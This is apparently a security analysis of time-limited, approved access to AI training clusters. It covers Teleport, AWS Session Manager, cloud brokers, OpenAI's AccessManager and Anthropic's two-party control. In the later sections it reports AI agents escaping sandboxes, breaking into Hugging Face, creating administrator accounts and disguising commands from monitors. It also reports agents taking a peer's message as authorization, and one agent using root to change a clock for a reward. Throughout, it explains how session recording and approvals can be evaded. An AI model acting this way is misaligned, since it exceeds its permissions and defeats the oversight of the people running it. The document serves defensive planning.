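The setting in the first row determines whether open sessions end when a four-hour grant expires. Teleport's *Cluster Auth Preferences Resource Reference* lists disconnection at expiry as off by default, so open sessions outlast the certificate, as they do in standard OpenSSH. Teleport also doesn't close idle sessions unless an administrator sets a timeout, so a forgotten shell could stay open for days. The marketing claim that access ends with the task is inaccurate in any case, because Teleport limits access by time and can't detect when Priya has fixed the run.

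Disconnection can interrupt an engineer in the middle of a repair. Engineers can avoid this by requesting a new grant before the old one ends, as GitLab allows its engineers to do.

The per-session check helps most against stolen files. A thief who copies Priya's key and certificate cannot open a session without passing the check, which usually means touching her security key. Teleport's *Per-session MFA* gives this protection as the feature's purpose. The check also makes it hard for an AI agent on her laptop to open a session without her noticing. It does not stop an intruder on the laptop from typing into a session she has already opened.

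On Kubernetes clusters, the check applies to every `kubectl` command, which becomes tedious. Users can start a local proxy that prompts them once and then lets later commands through. An AI agent working in the same shell could then also run commands without Priya touching anything.

### What a recording shows

Teleport's standard recording captures the text the user saw but not keystrokes, so passwords that the terminal hides usually stay out of it. However, if Priya runs a script, the recording includes the script's output but not the commands inside it. Teleport warns that users can also conceal commands by encoding them or changing the terminal's settings.

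The optional kernel-level recorder fills many of these gaps. It uses BPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the operating system's kernel. Teleport's *Enhanced Session Recording for SSH with BPF* describes three kinds of event:

- A command event names the program and its arguments, including programs that a script starts.
- A network event gives the program, the destination address and the port.
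- A disk event lists a file that the session opened.

When an administrator turns the recorder on, it logs commands and network connections, but it logs file events only if a role adds them. Under the defaults, an engineer could open a checkpoint without leaving a file event. The sample network event also has no field for the amount of data transferred, so if a cluster regularly sends files to an outside storage service, a connection that uploads a checkpoint could look the same as one that uploads a log. Copies made with `scp` through Teleport leave better evidence, because Teleport's *Audit Events and Records* lists the file's path and length among the logged details.

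The recorder can also miss commands that a background service starts on the user's behalf. Teleport gives the Linux task scheduler as an example. Slurm also starts jobs through a background service, so Priya's session recording would probably miss a command she submits as a job. This is a large gap on a training cluster, where most work runs as jobs.

Recordings are least reliable for users with root access, who can disable the recorder, change how Teleport runs or tamper with the kernel. Red Hat's *Recording sessions* gives the same warning about Red Hat's own recorder. Teleport adds that recordings may be incomplete for users with `ptrace` privileges, which let one process inspect another. Engineers who repair training runs are likely to have these privileges, because tools that print what a hung process is doing often need them.

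By default, Teleport's node agent writes the session recording to the node's own disk and uploads it when the session ends, so someone with root on the node can delete or alter it before then. Teleport can encrypt the recording, which makes it harder to alter but does not prevent deletion. If recording fails, for example because the disk is full, Teleport by default lets the session continue unrecorded. A strict setting ends the session instead.

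Synchronous recording is stronger because the node agent sends each event to the Auth Service as it happens, and Teleport ends the session if it cannot save an event. A malicious engineer with root might still hide later activity, but could not remove events already sent.

A company can also record sessions at the Proxy, which root on the node cannot reach. The Proxy then has to decrypt the traffic, which Teleport considers less secure because an attacker with physical access to the Proxy server could see everyone's sessions and the client keys in its memory. Teleport's documentation says the Proxy stores no secrets when the node records, although this overlooks the browser users' certificates. Synchronous recording at the node seems the better choice for most clusters.

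Someone also has to review the recordings. Teleport sells an add-on that uses a language model to summarize them. This could help a small security team find an odd session among thousands, but a malicious engineer could try to mislead the model through the text in their own session. If an outside provider runs the model, that provider also receives terminal text from the training nodes.

### Sessions that need an observer

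In a moderated session, the second person is present while the work happens. Priya's shell stays on hold until a colleague with the required role joins. The colleague sees her terminal live and can end the session with one key. If the colleague leaves, Teleport ends the session unless the policy allows it to pause instead. Teleport's *Joining Sessions* lists moderated sessions as an Enterprise feature also.

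When the per-session check is on, Teleport also asks the moderator to authenticate again every 30 seconds to confirm they are still there, and it disconnects a moderator who doesn't respond for 60 seconds. A four-hour session therefore involves 480 prompts. Few companies could staff this for routine debugging, so it better suits short, dangerous tasks, such as work on a node that holds a finished model.

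Moderators must also approve file transfers in these sessions, but only those made with Teleport's own transfer feature. A program that Priya starts in the shell could still send data out over the network, and the moderator would see only what it prints. A moderator who knows the system well can ask Priya to explain a script before she runs it, a check that recording doesn't provide. With such a moderator, moderation is Teleport's strongest control against a malicious employee.

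Companies with several training clusters need to set the rule in each one. If an administrator links two Teleport clusters, a requirement in the main cluster applies in the other only if the corresponding role there also includes it.

### A hung run during an outage

A training run can continue without Teleport because the nodes exchange their results directly. However, Teleport can also issue short-lived certificates to jobs, and a job that needs one to save checkpoints could fail if it cannot renew it. For other runs, a Teleport outage matters when something breaks and an engineer has to log in to a node.

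If the identity provider fails at 03:00, an engineer who logged in during the evening still has a valid certificate, but the certificate of one who logged in at 09:00 expired at 21:00. The reference settings allow local Teleport accounts alongside single sign-on. These could serve as a fallback, but they are standing accounts that the identity provider does not control.

If the Auth Service fails, nobody can obtain new certificates or approvals. Open sessions can continue under the default recording mode, and Teleport uploads the recordings later. Under synchronous recording, open sessions end, possibly during a repair, because Teleport can no longer save the events. A company that uses synchronous recording to stop its own engineers from erasing recordings therefore needs a very reliable Auth Service.

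Teleport's *Configuring Break-Glass SSH Access for Disaster Recovery* describes an emergency route for these cases, and for a crashed node agent. Each node runs an ordinary OpenSSH server next to Teleport. For the `breakglass` account, that server accepts certificates from Teleport's CA and ignores plain keys. A small program on a separate, protected machine obtains a new 24-hour certificate every two hours, so when Teleport goes down, that machine holds a certificate with at least 22 hours left. If the outage looks likely to last longer, engineers must use that time to set up another way in.

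Logins by this route need no approval, and Teleport neither records nor logs them. The emergency machine always holds a working certificate for every node that has the route, so anyone who can read its files effectively has standing access, even though each certificate lasts only a day. The route doesn't help if an attacker has taken over the CA, because the emergency servers trust the same CA. CCAT's hardware tokens with permanent keys don't depend on the CA and still work after a long outage, but an administrator has to remove them by hand.

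Teleport advises investigating any use of the account immediately. Investigators will have less evidence than after an ordinary session. The node's OpenSSH log should show the login, but engineers need `sudo` for emergency repairs and could use it to edit that log, so the node should send a copy of each entry elsewhere as it is written. The certificate belongs to a program rather than a person, so only the emergency machine's login records can show who was using it. Without a recording, investigators cannot be sure what the engineer changed. The cautious course is to rebuild the node, check shared storage for new keys, and compare the training code and latest checkpoints with copies from before the outage.

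## AWS Session Manager on SageMaker HyperPod clusters

A company that rents its cluster from a cloud provider can use the provider's own access broker instead of installing one like Teleport. AWS includes its broker, Session Manager, in HyperPod, its managed service for large training clusters. These clusters run on either Slurm or EKS, AWS's version of Kubernetes. HyperPod can replace or reboot unhealthy nodes automatically. But according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod now supports node actions from the console* (2026), operators still often need to connect to nodes to troubleshoot.

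### From an AWS login to a shell

Suppose Priya's run hangs on a HyperPod cluster. She gets a shell as follows.

1. She signs in to AWS and receives credentials for a role in IAM, AWS's system for identities and permissions.
2. She runs `aws ssm start-session` with the node's name, which combines the IDs of the cluster and the machine with the name of its node group. She can also open the shell from AWS's web console.
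3. AWS checks that her role includes the permission `ssm:StartSession` for that node.
4. AWS contacts the SSM Agent, a program that comes installed on HyperPod nodes. The agent communicates with AWS over outbound HTTPS connections, as Tailscale's *Access an EC2 instance with AWS Systems Manager Session Manager* explains.
5. The agent starts a shell under a Linux account on the node and relays the text in both directions.

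AWS's documents are inconsistent about which Linux account a session starts in. *Accessing your SageMaker HyperPod cluster nodes* shows a session that starts as root, while *Mapping cluster users to IAM principals for access* gives the default as `ssm-user`, a generic account. The difference may not matter much, because Session Manager normally gives `ssm-user` full `sudo` rights, and either way everyone who connects uses the same account.

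Session Manager's Run As feature starts each person's sessions under their own Linux account. An administrator adds a tag named `SSMSessionRunAs` to Priya's IAM role, with her Linux username as its value. If that account doesn't exist on the node, the session fails. Anyone who can edit the tag could presumably start sessions as a colleague, so the company has to restrict that permission too.

### IAM permissions in place of keys

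Session Manager removes the need for an open SSH port, a jump host or a public key on every node, as AWS's *SSH Into Your HyperPod Cluster* points out, so a private key from an old backup is not enough to get in.

With Session Manager, AWS credentials control access to the nodes in place of an SSH key. If Priya keeps a permanent AWS access key on her laptop, the company has replaced one standing credential with another, and a thief could use it from anywhere unless a policy restricts where requests can come from. Anyone who can edit IAM policies can grant themselves a shell on any node. Session Manager cannot open a shell if the AWS service fails or the node loses its network connection to it.

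AWS's sample policy for scientists on HyperPod grants `ssm:StartSession` on all resources with no expiry, which amounts to standing access to every machine in the account that Session Manager can reach. It also lets scientists terminate anyone's session. The policy in the separate SSH guide is better because it covers one named cluster and lets users end only their own sessions, but it doesn't expire either.

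### Just-in-time node access

AWS introduced just-in-time node access in April 2025 (AWS, 2025). With this feature, engineers may request access but may not start sessions directly. Three types of policy determine what happens to a request.

| Policy | Effect | How long access lasts | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval | Admits people who meet written conditions | One hour, fixed | One AWS account and region |
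| Manual approval | Sends the request to named approvers | 1 to 336 hours | One AWS account and region |
| Deny access | Prevents automatic approval | Not applicable | Every account in the organization |

If no approval policy covers a node, nobody can request access to it. A manual policy selects nodes by their tags and can have up to five levels of approval, with up to five approvers at each, according to AWS's *Create manual approval policies for just-in-time node access*. A manual grant can last up to two weeks, which is hard to reconcile with granting access for a single fault.

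Automatic policies can check a person's group or job details against a node's tags. AWS suggests one that admits members of an on-call group during incidents. The one-hour limit restricts how long a copied token can be used, but an engineer who still meets the conditions can presumably request another hour immediately.

A central security team can use the deny policy to block automatic approval on all nodes tagged as training nodes, even if the training team administers its own AWS account. The policy does not block manual approval, and each account manages its own manual approval policies. The central team can therefore require human approval, but the training account's administrators may still be able to choose the approvers.

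Priya must give a reason for her request, of up to 256 characters. Approvers can receive the request by email, Slack or Microsoft Teams. Once they approve it, she can open as many sessions as she needs until the grant ends or an approver revokes the approval. AWS uses a temporary token to open each session. It keeps the requests for a year, according to AWS's *Just-in-time node access using Systems Manager*.

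The setup has two weaknesses. First, AWS's *Setting up just-in-time access with Systems Manager* warns that turning the feature on leaves existing IAM permissions unchanged. If Priya still has the sample scientist policy, she can skip the request and connect as before. To prevent this, an administrator has to remove `ssm:StartSession` from every policy that applies to her.

Second, IAM rules on the request cannot check whether the person used multi-factor authentication or whether the request came from a particular private network. The company therefore has to enforce multi-factor authentication when Priya signs in to AWS. An intruder on her laptop could then use her open login to file a request without her security key.

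It is also unclear whether the feature works on HyperPod nodes. AWS's launch post lists ordinary AWS virtual machines, on-premises machines and machines in other clouds, but not HyperPod. AWS says the temporary token's permissions cover "managed instances", and the sample policy in the HyperPod SSH guide treats cluster nodes as managed instances. The token might therefore work, but the approval policies would also have to recognize the nodes. A company should test the feature on a real cluster before relying on it.

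A company can also build a simple version with IAM. The policy in AWS's SSH guide already limits a user to one cluster. Adding an expiry time to its condition, as below, lets Priya start sessions on that cluster only until 14:00 UTC.

```
"Condition": {
  "DateLessThan": {"aws:CurrentTime": "2026-10-07T14:00:00Z"},
  "StringLike": {"ssm:resourceTag/sagemaker:cluster-name": "train-01"}
}
```

In the full policy, this condition applies to the permission to start sessions on HyperPod nodes, and a separate statement allows the standard shell. AWS's version also allows SSH through the tunnel, but a company that wants a log of each session should leave that out. The company would still need software that collects an approval before attaching this policy to Priya's role. The expiry has no effect if another of her policies permanently grants the same permission.

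### When the session ends

AWS does not automatically close just-in-time sessions when the approved access window ends. It recommends setting a maximum session duration and an idle timeout, and claims that these prevent people from staying connected beyond that window.

That claim is too strong because the maximum duration applies to each session rather than to the grant. Suppose Priya's grant ends at 14:00 and the maximum is one hour. If she opens a session at 13:59, it can last until 14:59. By default there is no maximum, and administrators can set one of up to 1,440 minutes, according to AWS's *Specify maximum session duration*. With a 1,440-minute maximum, her session could last until 13:59 the next day.

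A shorter maximum reduces the overrun but interrupts long repairs more often. The company would need its own scheduled program to close every session at 14:00.

Session Manager ends idle sessions after 20 minutes by default, and administrators can set the timeout to between 1 and 60 minutes. Typing, resizing the window, or reconnecting after a network fault resets the timer, according to AWS's *Specify an idle session timeout value*. A session can therefore outlast the timeout even if nobody types a command. The default is stricter than Teleport's, which is to have no idle timeout.

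### What Session Manager logs

Session Manager can log the commands a person enters and the output, but an administrator has to turn logging on and choose where to send the logs. Since 2020, Session Manager has been able to stream logs during the session instead of sending them when it ends. Each streamed entry identifies the user, the machine and the session, according to AWS's *Now customize the idle session timeout value and stream session logs* (2020).

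Session logging depends on the node's own IAM role, which needs permission to write the logs, according to AWS's troubleshooting advice. AWS's standard role for HyperPod nodes can write to AWS's logging service, but the permissions AWS lists for S3, its file storage service, only cover listing and retrieving set-up scripts. A company that wants session logs in S3 would have to add write permission. As with Teleport, streaming the log makes it harder for someone with root on the node to remove it.

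Session Manager can also carry SSH connections, but it does not log their commands or output. AWS's *Enabling and disabling session logging* (2025) confirms this for both SSH and port forwarding. In an ordinary session, the agent starts the shell, so it handles the text before encrypting it and sending it to AWS. With SSH, the user's laptop encrypts the text and the SSH server on the node decrypts it, so the agent passes along data that it has no key to read.

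AWS attributes both gaps to this encryption, but that doesn't fully explain the port forwarding gap. A forwarded connection may carry unencrypted data, such as a request to a web page on the node, but the agent still passes it along as raw network traffic, with no terminal session to record.

AWS can still record that Priya opened a connection. To find out what she did over SSH, the company needs a recorder on the node, such as the kernel-level one that Teleport offers.

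AWS's HyperPod guides lead users to SSH, which lets them connect code editors such as Visual Studio Code. The `easy-ssh.sh` script sets up the connection, and the SSH guide shows how to copy files from the cluster with `scp`. An engineer could copy a checkpoint this way without Session Manager logging the file's name or contents.

### Ways around Session Manager

The SSH setup also puts a standing key back on the node. Under AWS's instructions, the user opens a Session Manager shell, adds a public key to `authorized_keys`, and connects with SSH from then on. The sample commands create a private key with an empty passphrase, like the ones intruders captured before they entered the Leibniz centre in 2020. Opening the tunnel requires `ssm:StartSession`, so a thief with only that key still could not reach the SSH port from the internet, and the larger risk is from someone already inside the cluster.

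On Slurm clusters, AWS's user setup puts key pairs on shared storage that let users `ssh` between nodes without a password. Nodes with Amazon's fast network adapters must also accept all traffic from each other, according to AWS's *Prerequisites for using SageMaker HyperPod* (2026). A user who is granted access to one node and connects under their own account can therefore log in to the others without further approval. Slurm's `pam_slurm_adopt` would restrict users to nodes where they have a running job. An older AWS user-creation script also has an option to give the new user `sudo` rights on every node.

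Other routes don't require Session Manager or SSH at all.

| Route | What the person needs | What could limit it |
|---|---|---|
| `kubectl exec` on an EKS cluster | Kubernetes permission to run commands in containers | Time limits on that permission |
| A training job | Permission to submit jobs | Code review and egress limits |
| AWS Run Command | `ssm:SendCommand` | Removing the permission from ordinary users |
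| Node set-up scripts | Permission to edit files in the scripts' storage bucket | A second person's approval for each change |
| Checkpoints in S3 | Permission to read the bucket | Separate, stricter permissions for checkpoints |

On an EKS cluster, Session Manager opens a shell on the node itself. AWS's *SSM Login* recommends it for faults such as a full disk or a low-level GPU error. For a fault in the training program, an engineer would more likely use `kubectl exec` to open a shell in the container, which can be closer to the model weights than the node shell. Kubernetes checks a separate permission, so an engineer whose `ssm:StartSession` permission has expired can still open a container shell. Session Manager doesn't log that shell. The Kubernetes audit log can record that someone opened it, but not the commands they type there.

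Jobs are harder to restrict because submitting them is a researcher's normal work. A job can run any code the researcher chooses, with the researcher's access to files. Researchers could still run code this way even if nobody had permission to log in.

Run Command, a related AWS tool, runs a script on many machines at once, normally as root. AWS's SSH guide suggests that companies consider adding permission to use it on clusters with several users. A user with that permission can run commands without opening a session, so session limits and logs don't apply, although AWS records the command separately.

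The set-up scripts could give an intruder access that lasts much longer than a session. HyperPod nodes download these scripts from S3 when they first start. In the older version of AWS's guide, one script reads a text file of usernames and creates the accounts. An intruder who can edit the script could add their own key. On a large cluster, the change would soon take effect, because hardware fails often and each replacement node would run the altered script.

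A company that wants to limit access to training nodes to four hours must therefore apply that limit to all of these permissions or restrict them in some other way. Jobs and checkpoint storage need different controls because training depends on them continuously.

### Google Cloud and Azure

Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure divide these tasks among several services. On Google Cloud, OS Login checks a person's IAM role when they log in to a virtual machine, Identity-Aware Proxy carries the SSH connection, and Privileged Access Manager grants temporary roles. On Azure, Bastion carries the connection and Privileged Identity Management grants temporary roles.

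| Provider | What expires | Who approves | What the service can record |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Permission to start sessions | Named approvers or an automatic rule | Requests, plus commands and output in ordinary sessions |
| Google Cloud | A temporary IAM role | Named approvers, or nobody if the company chooses | Requests, approvals and connections, but not terminal contents |
| Azure | An activated role | Named approvers, or nobody if the company chooses | Requests and activations, plus Bastion sessions in its Premium tier |

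Google's proxy carries encrypted SSH traffic without decrypting it, so it can't see what happens in the session. The same is true of Session Manager when it carries an SSH connection. Google's proxy also connects to the machine's SSH port, so the company has to keep that port open to Google's proxy addresses, whereas Session Manager's ordinary shell doesn't need an SSH port.

Azure Bastion can record sessions that an engineer opens in a browser, because Bastion itself runs the SSH client. It does not record those the engineer opens with an SSH client on their own laptop. As with certificates, the temporary role has limited value if the machine still accepts ordinary SSH keys.

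## OpenAI's AccessManager: expiring grants in research clusters

OpenAI built its research clusters on Azure and Kubernetes but wrote its own service, AccessManager, to control who can use them. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes the service's design in three paragraphs, but not how strictly the company applies it.

Staff log in through Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, which can require further proof of identity when a new session looks risky. Kubernetes checks each person's role before allowing any action in a cluster. AccessManager handles requests for additional roles.

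### From a search to a grant

Suppose Priya works at OpenAI and needs to read a checkpoint to find out why a run failed. Based on OpenAI's description, her request would go roughly as follows.

1. She searches AccessManager for the storage account that holds the checkpoint.
2. GPT-4 suggests roles that would give her access to it.
3. She chooses a role and requests it.
4. AccessManager passes the request to the approvers that the policy for that role specifies.
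5. Because the storage holds model weights, the request needs multi-party approval.
6. If the approvers agree, she receives a grant that expires after a set time unless she renews it.

OpenAI added GPT-4 to suggest roles because people otherwise rely on broad, generic ones. Without a suggestion, Priya might request a role that opens all research storage when she needs only one account. She still decides what to request. If the policy requires approval, the approvers can catch a bad suggestion; otherwise, she is the only check. She will notice if a role is too narrow because her work will fail, but she may never notice if it is too broad.

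OpenAI describes expiry only for sensitive resources, so other roles may grant standing access. It also doesn't explain what renewal involves. Priya's approvers may have to review each renewal afresh, as GitLab's do. If she can instead renew with a click, her access could last as long as the self-renewing certificates at the CCAT telescope project.

Changes made under a grant can also remain after it expires. OpenAI partly addresses this by keeping the expected configuration of its infrastructure as code. An automated system enforces that configuration, usually several times a day. If Priya used temporary rights to loosen a network rule by hand, the system should undo the change within hours. To make it permanent, she would have to change the code, and merging code for deployment requires multi-party approval.

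### The missing rule for a shell

OpenAI specifies multi-party approval for access to storage that holds model weights, but gives no rule for shell access to a training node, whose memory may hold the same weights.

AccessManager probably covers such shells, since OpenAI presents it as the way to manage researchers' access to both its clusters and storage. But Priya might need only one approval, or none, for a shell in a training container. The training program there has to save checkpoints, so it already has some access to the storage. Priya could perhaps copy weights using the program's permission, without requesting storage access herself.

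OpenAI also doesn't disclose how long grants last, how many people must approve them, how many people can reach the weights at any time, or how often approvers refuse. A grant that expires after a specified period could last an hour or three months, and multi-party approval could require the agreement of one colleague or two.

OpenAI also allows exceptions to its security rules, with "appropriate compensating controls", because research sometimes needs infrastructure to change quickly. For example, an exception might give a team standing access but record its sessions. That could be reasonable, but OpenAI doesn't say how many exceptions exist or whether they expire.

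OpenAI is justified in withholding the details of its detection systems, because those details would help an intruder avoid detection. Knowing the typical length of a grant would help an intruder much less. OpenAI reports that an outside consultancy tested the research environment for weaknesses, but OpenAI didn't publish the results.

### OpenAI's statements in 2026

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, supports part of the 2024 account. It lists encryption, multi-factor authentication, multi-party approval and detailed logging among the protections for unreleased weights, but doesn't mention AccessManager or expiring grants. For staff who reach model parameters through an interface, OpenAI limits the rate of access and regularly reviews the access controls. Companies usually need such reviews for permissions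 that don't expire, although OpenAI may use both reviews and expiring grants.

The 2024 description of the clusters may also be out of date. OpenAI's job advertisement for an *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform* describes protecting model weights and other systems "across multiple cloud environments". AccessManager or a successor would have to cover the separate roles and login system of each additional cloud.

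In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The following month, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had reconfigured its research environment to "reduce standing privileges" and remove potentially vulnerable shared services. Some standing privileges were therefore still in place two years after OpenAI described AccessManager. The company doesn't say how many remain, or whether people or software held them.

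OpenAI made these changes partly because of the incident and partly because it had found that Astra, then unreleased, might have critical cyber capabilities. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI applies its strictest safeguards to Astra and other cyber-related work, so other research may run under looser ones.

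A week later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) added that the company was "further controlling access to model weights", but did not explain how.

The clean-up also showed that an approval rule for opening the weight storage protects only the copies that the company knows about and keeps there. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, staff moved checkpoints of the main model involved into restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original research locations. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using this family of models was shut down. Six days later, OpenAI shut down another, little-used checkpoint from the same family.

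### Credentials in the Hugging Face incident

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another exchanged messages through a shared service, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A team from METR, which evaluates AI models, worked at OpenAI's premises for six days but did not examine the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems or the company's planned fixes. The evidence on those therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

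The shared service supplied agents with software packages. OpenAI acknowledges that, by design, many workloads used the same credential for it. As with a shared account, the log may not show which agent took a given action, and revoking the credential cuts off every workload that uses it.

The incident is a rough test of what expiry can do, because revoking a credential has the same effect as letting it expire early. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over the package service. It took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and began removing the shared credential from new workloads. By 8 July, agents had used another flaw in the rebuilt service to reach the internet again. METR found that agents could exchange messages with only the minimal permissions needed to install packages, so a narrower grant would not have helped unless it had excluded the service altogether.

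The agents also created access that nobody had requested or approved. On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Agents had obtained a signing key, which let them create new administrator credentials whenever old ones stopped working, as an intruder with a certificate authority's key could.

At OpenAI, the agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security-monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). At Hugging Face, they read a secret belonging to the company's tool for managing access to Kubernetes. That secret let them list about 54 Kubernetes destinations and gave them administrator-level permission to view a cluster's inventory. An access broker needs its own credentials, which are often standing ones.

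Expiry would probably have helped in one respect. An agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. If they had lasted only a day, most would probably have been useless when the agent found them.

OpenAI's summary of the incident mentions no theft of model weights, but the attack was fast enough to concern anyone who sets time limits on access. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running code in one container to having administrative access across several clusters in less than 13 hours, compared with the 12-hour life of a standard certificate at Isambard-AI.

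### An agent with someone else's permission

The agents in July mostly got in by exploiting software flaws. An agent that an engineer puts to work on a cluster may not need to, because it can use existing access.

Suppose Priya receives a two-hour grant to investigate a hung run and starts a coding agent in her shell. Her approvers considered her identity, her reason for the request and perhaps her judgment. The agent inherits her access, and the node cannot distinguish its commands from hers. If the agent decides that it needs a file from another project and Priya's account can read that file, the agent can read it without further approval.

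The training job has its own credential for checkpoint storage and cannot wait for someone to approve each use. According to OpenAI's 2024 description, only authorized workloads and users can access secrets, but an agent inside an authorized workload may pass that check.

| How the agent gets access | Whose name the log shows | What happens when Priya's grant ends |
|---|---|---|
| It works in Priya's shell | Priya's | It keeps access until something closes the shell |
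| It uses the training job's credential | The job's | Nothing, because the credential belongs to the job |
| It has its own identity and grant | The agent's | Its own grant sets the limit, unless the company ties the two together |

### Just-in-time access for agents

OpenAI's plan after the incident focuses on network isolation, stronger sandboxes, testing and monitoring. OpenAI calls least privilege (giving each user only the access it needs) as vital as ever, but the plan doesn't give each agent a separate identity or make agents' grants expire. These priorities are defensible, since the agents exploited flaws that no approval rule would have fixed. But for an agent that does routine work on a cluster, separate identities and expiring grants would close the first two routes in the table.

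A separate identity lets the company see what one agent did and revoke its access without locking out Priya or stopping the run. The log should also record that the agent was working for her. The separation is useful only if the agent cannot reach her login token or the job's storage credential. This rules out running the agent under her account on her laptop, which is the easiest way to start one.

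The grant should then cover one task. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* argues that companies often review people's permissions every quarter, but short-lived agents need a system that sets limits in real time. This reasoning is sound because one instruction can start several tasks that each need different data. For the hung run, Priya's agent might get permission to read logs and process states on sixteen nodes for twenty minutes. It could not read checkpoints or submit jobs, and any agent it started would need a grant no wider than its own.

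Excess permissions matter even when the task is harmless. In OpenAI's training, an agent had to give a post on a test website a particular timestamp, but the website had no way to set one. The agent discovered that its browser had root privileges and used them to change the time. It received a reward, which could teach the model to do the same again. Priya's agent might also use whatever permissions it finds, so the company shouldn't rely on it to ignore those it doesn't need.

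Short grants also help because people respond slowly. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a problem. Responders then have up to 30 minutes to decide it is a false alarm before they are expected to pause the activity. An agent could therefore keep working for an hour after the system flags a problem, but a 20-minute grant would have expired by then. But the grant limits only permitted access, so IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) recommends strict egress controls and segmented networks alongside short-lived credentials.

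Someone also has to approve the grant, and the incident shows why another copy of the agent is a poor choice. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its task did not authorize it. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. According to OpenAI, the first agent treated the message as authorization and went ahead. The second agent had no authority to give permission, and it shared the first agent's interest in a high score.

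Using a different model as the approver may not be enough, because agents based on two models took part in the attack and read the same messages. Some agents refused to join, though, so a model can sometimes object when its peers don't. OpenAI has a product feature in which one model reviews another's commands before they run with elevated permissions. In preliminary tests on records of the incident, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. However, OpenAI ran the tests itself, after the event, and the agents had not been trying to get past that reviewer.

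The agent must also be unable to edit the evidence a reviewer relies on. METR found that agents had disguised some commands in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records. Either way, a record streamed off the node, as in Teleport's synchronous recording, would be safer evidence.

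Human approvers have an independent view but can still misjudge. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious network activity to an evaluation whose agents were using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

People also cannot review every request at this scale. METR reports that the July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. If 10,000 of them each made one request and a person spent a minute on each request, the reviews would take almost seven days without a break. A company would have to approve narrow requests, such as reading one run's logs, automatically under written rules and keep human approval for requests that could expose weights or change a training run.

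## Anthropic's two-party control over systems that hold weights

Anthropic requires at least one colleague to approve a request to open its weight storage, a rule it calls two-party control and has described publicly since 2023. OpenAI doesn't disclose how many colleagues must approve such a request. The people Anthropic says its security is not designed to stop include everyone who can get access to weights through two-party control.

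### From proposal to practice

In July 2023, Anthropic proposed two-party control for every system used to develop, train, host and deploy frontier models. Nobody would have persistent access to critical systems, and anyone who needed access would ask a coworker for it. Anthropic compared the rule to vaults that open only with two people's keys, and to reviews by several people in manufacturing, food, medicine and finance. It said large technology companies already used the rule widely to protect against both advanced attackers and their own staff. Anthropic, which was still introducing the rule itself, thought that even small AI companies could adopt it and suggested that governments require it of their AI and cloud suppliers.

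By May 2025, a version was in use. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security that the company introduced with its model Claude Opus 4. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of protections for models that might significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons such as biological or chemical ones. If Priya worked at Anthropic and needed access to weights, she would go through these steps:

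1. She authenticates with a physical security key.
2. She gives a justification.
3. A second person authorizes the request at the time she makes it.
4. Her permission ends automatically after a limited period, whose length Anthropic doesn't disclose.

The security key stops a thief who has only a user's password. Requiring a second person to approve access makes a hijacked account less useful, because the intruder must also deceive or compromise that person. Anthropic also argues that the rule gives its security team less to monitor, presumably because fewer people have access at any moment.

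This version is narrower than the 2023 proposal because it covers access to weights rather than every system involved in training. Someone could alter a run by changing the training code instead, which falls under separate rules for code review. According to Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, people review code before it enters shared codebases, which hold most of the important code for model development but only some of the research code.

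The February report lists ten controls that protect weights. Under one of them, a second employee must now approve requests for weights "and other sensitive resources". Three others limit what someone can do with a stolen credential.

| Control | Thief with a copied credential | Intruder on the engineer's laptop |
|---|---|---|
| A second employee approves access | Needs a grant that is already live, or must deceive the approver | Must deceive the approver or wait for a real grant |
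| Privileged cloud identities re-authenticate every hour | Loses access within an hour | Needs the engineer to authenticate again |
| Only approved devices can log in | Cannot log in from another computer | No obstacle |
| Privileged requests must come from approved networks | Cannot use the credential from elsewhere | No obstacle if the laptop is on an approved network |

Approval is the main obstacle for an intruder who stays on the laptop. The hourly rule applies to cloud identities, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it also closes a shell that is already open.

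### Standing access in 2026

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that it had been cutting back the permanent human and software accounts that could reach model weights or customer data. Some accounts therefore still had standing access to critical systems nearly three years after Anthropic proposed that nobody should, and some probably still do, because the company reported only a reduction.

This is hard to reconcile with the rule, described in the 2025 report, that any employee who needed access to weights had to request it. The remaining accounts may have given access to systems that held customer data but no weights. Some belonged to software, perhaps including training jobs, which the 2025 rule for employees doesn't mention. Others may have been exceptions to the rule. In May 2025, Anthropic said it still had to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, but didn't say how many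 there were.

Exceptions can last a long time if nobody monitors them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of a further Risk Report that Anthropic published that month, describes an example from a different safeguard. For eleven months, a setting left traffic from human-feedback vendors without the filters that block help with biological weapons, and it also stopped Anthropic from logging what the filters would have flagged. An exception to two-party control would be equally hard to find if it also removed the record of its use.

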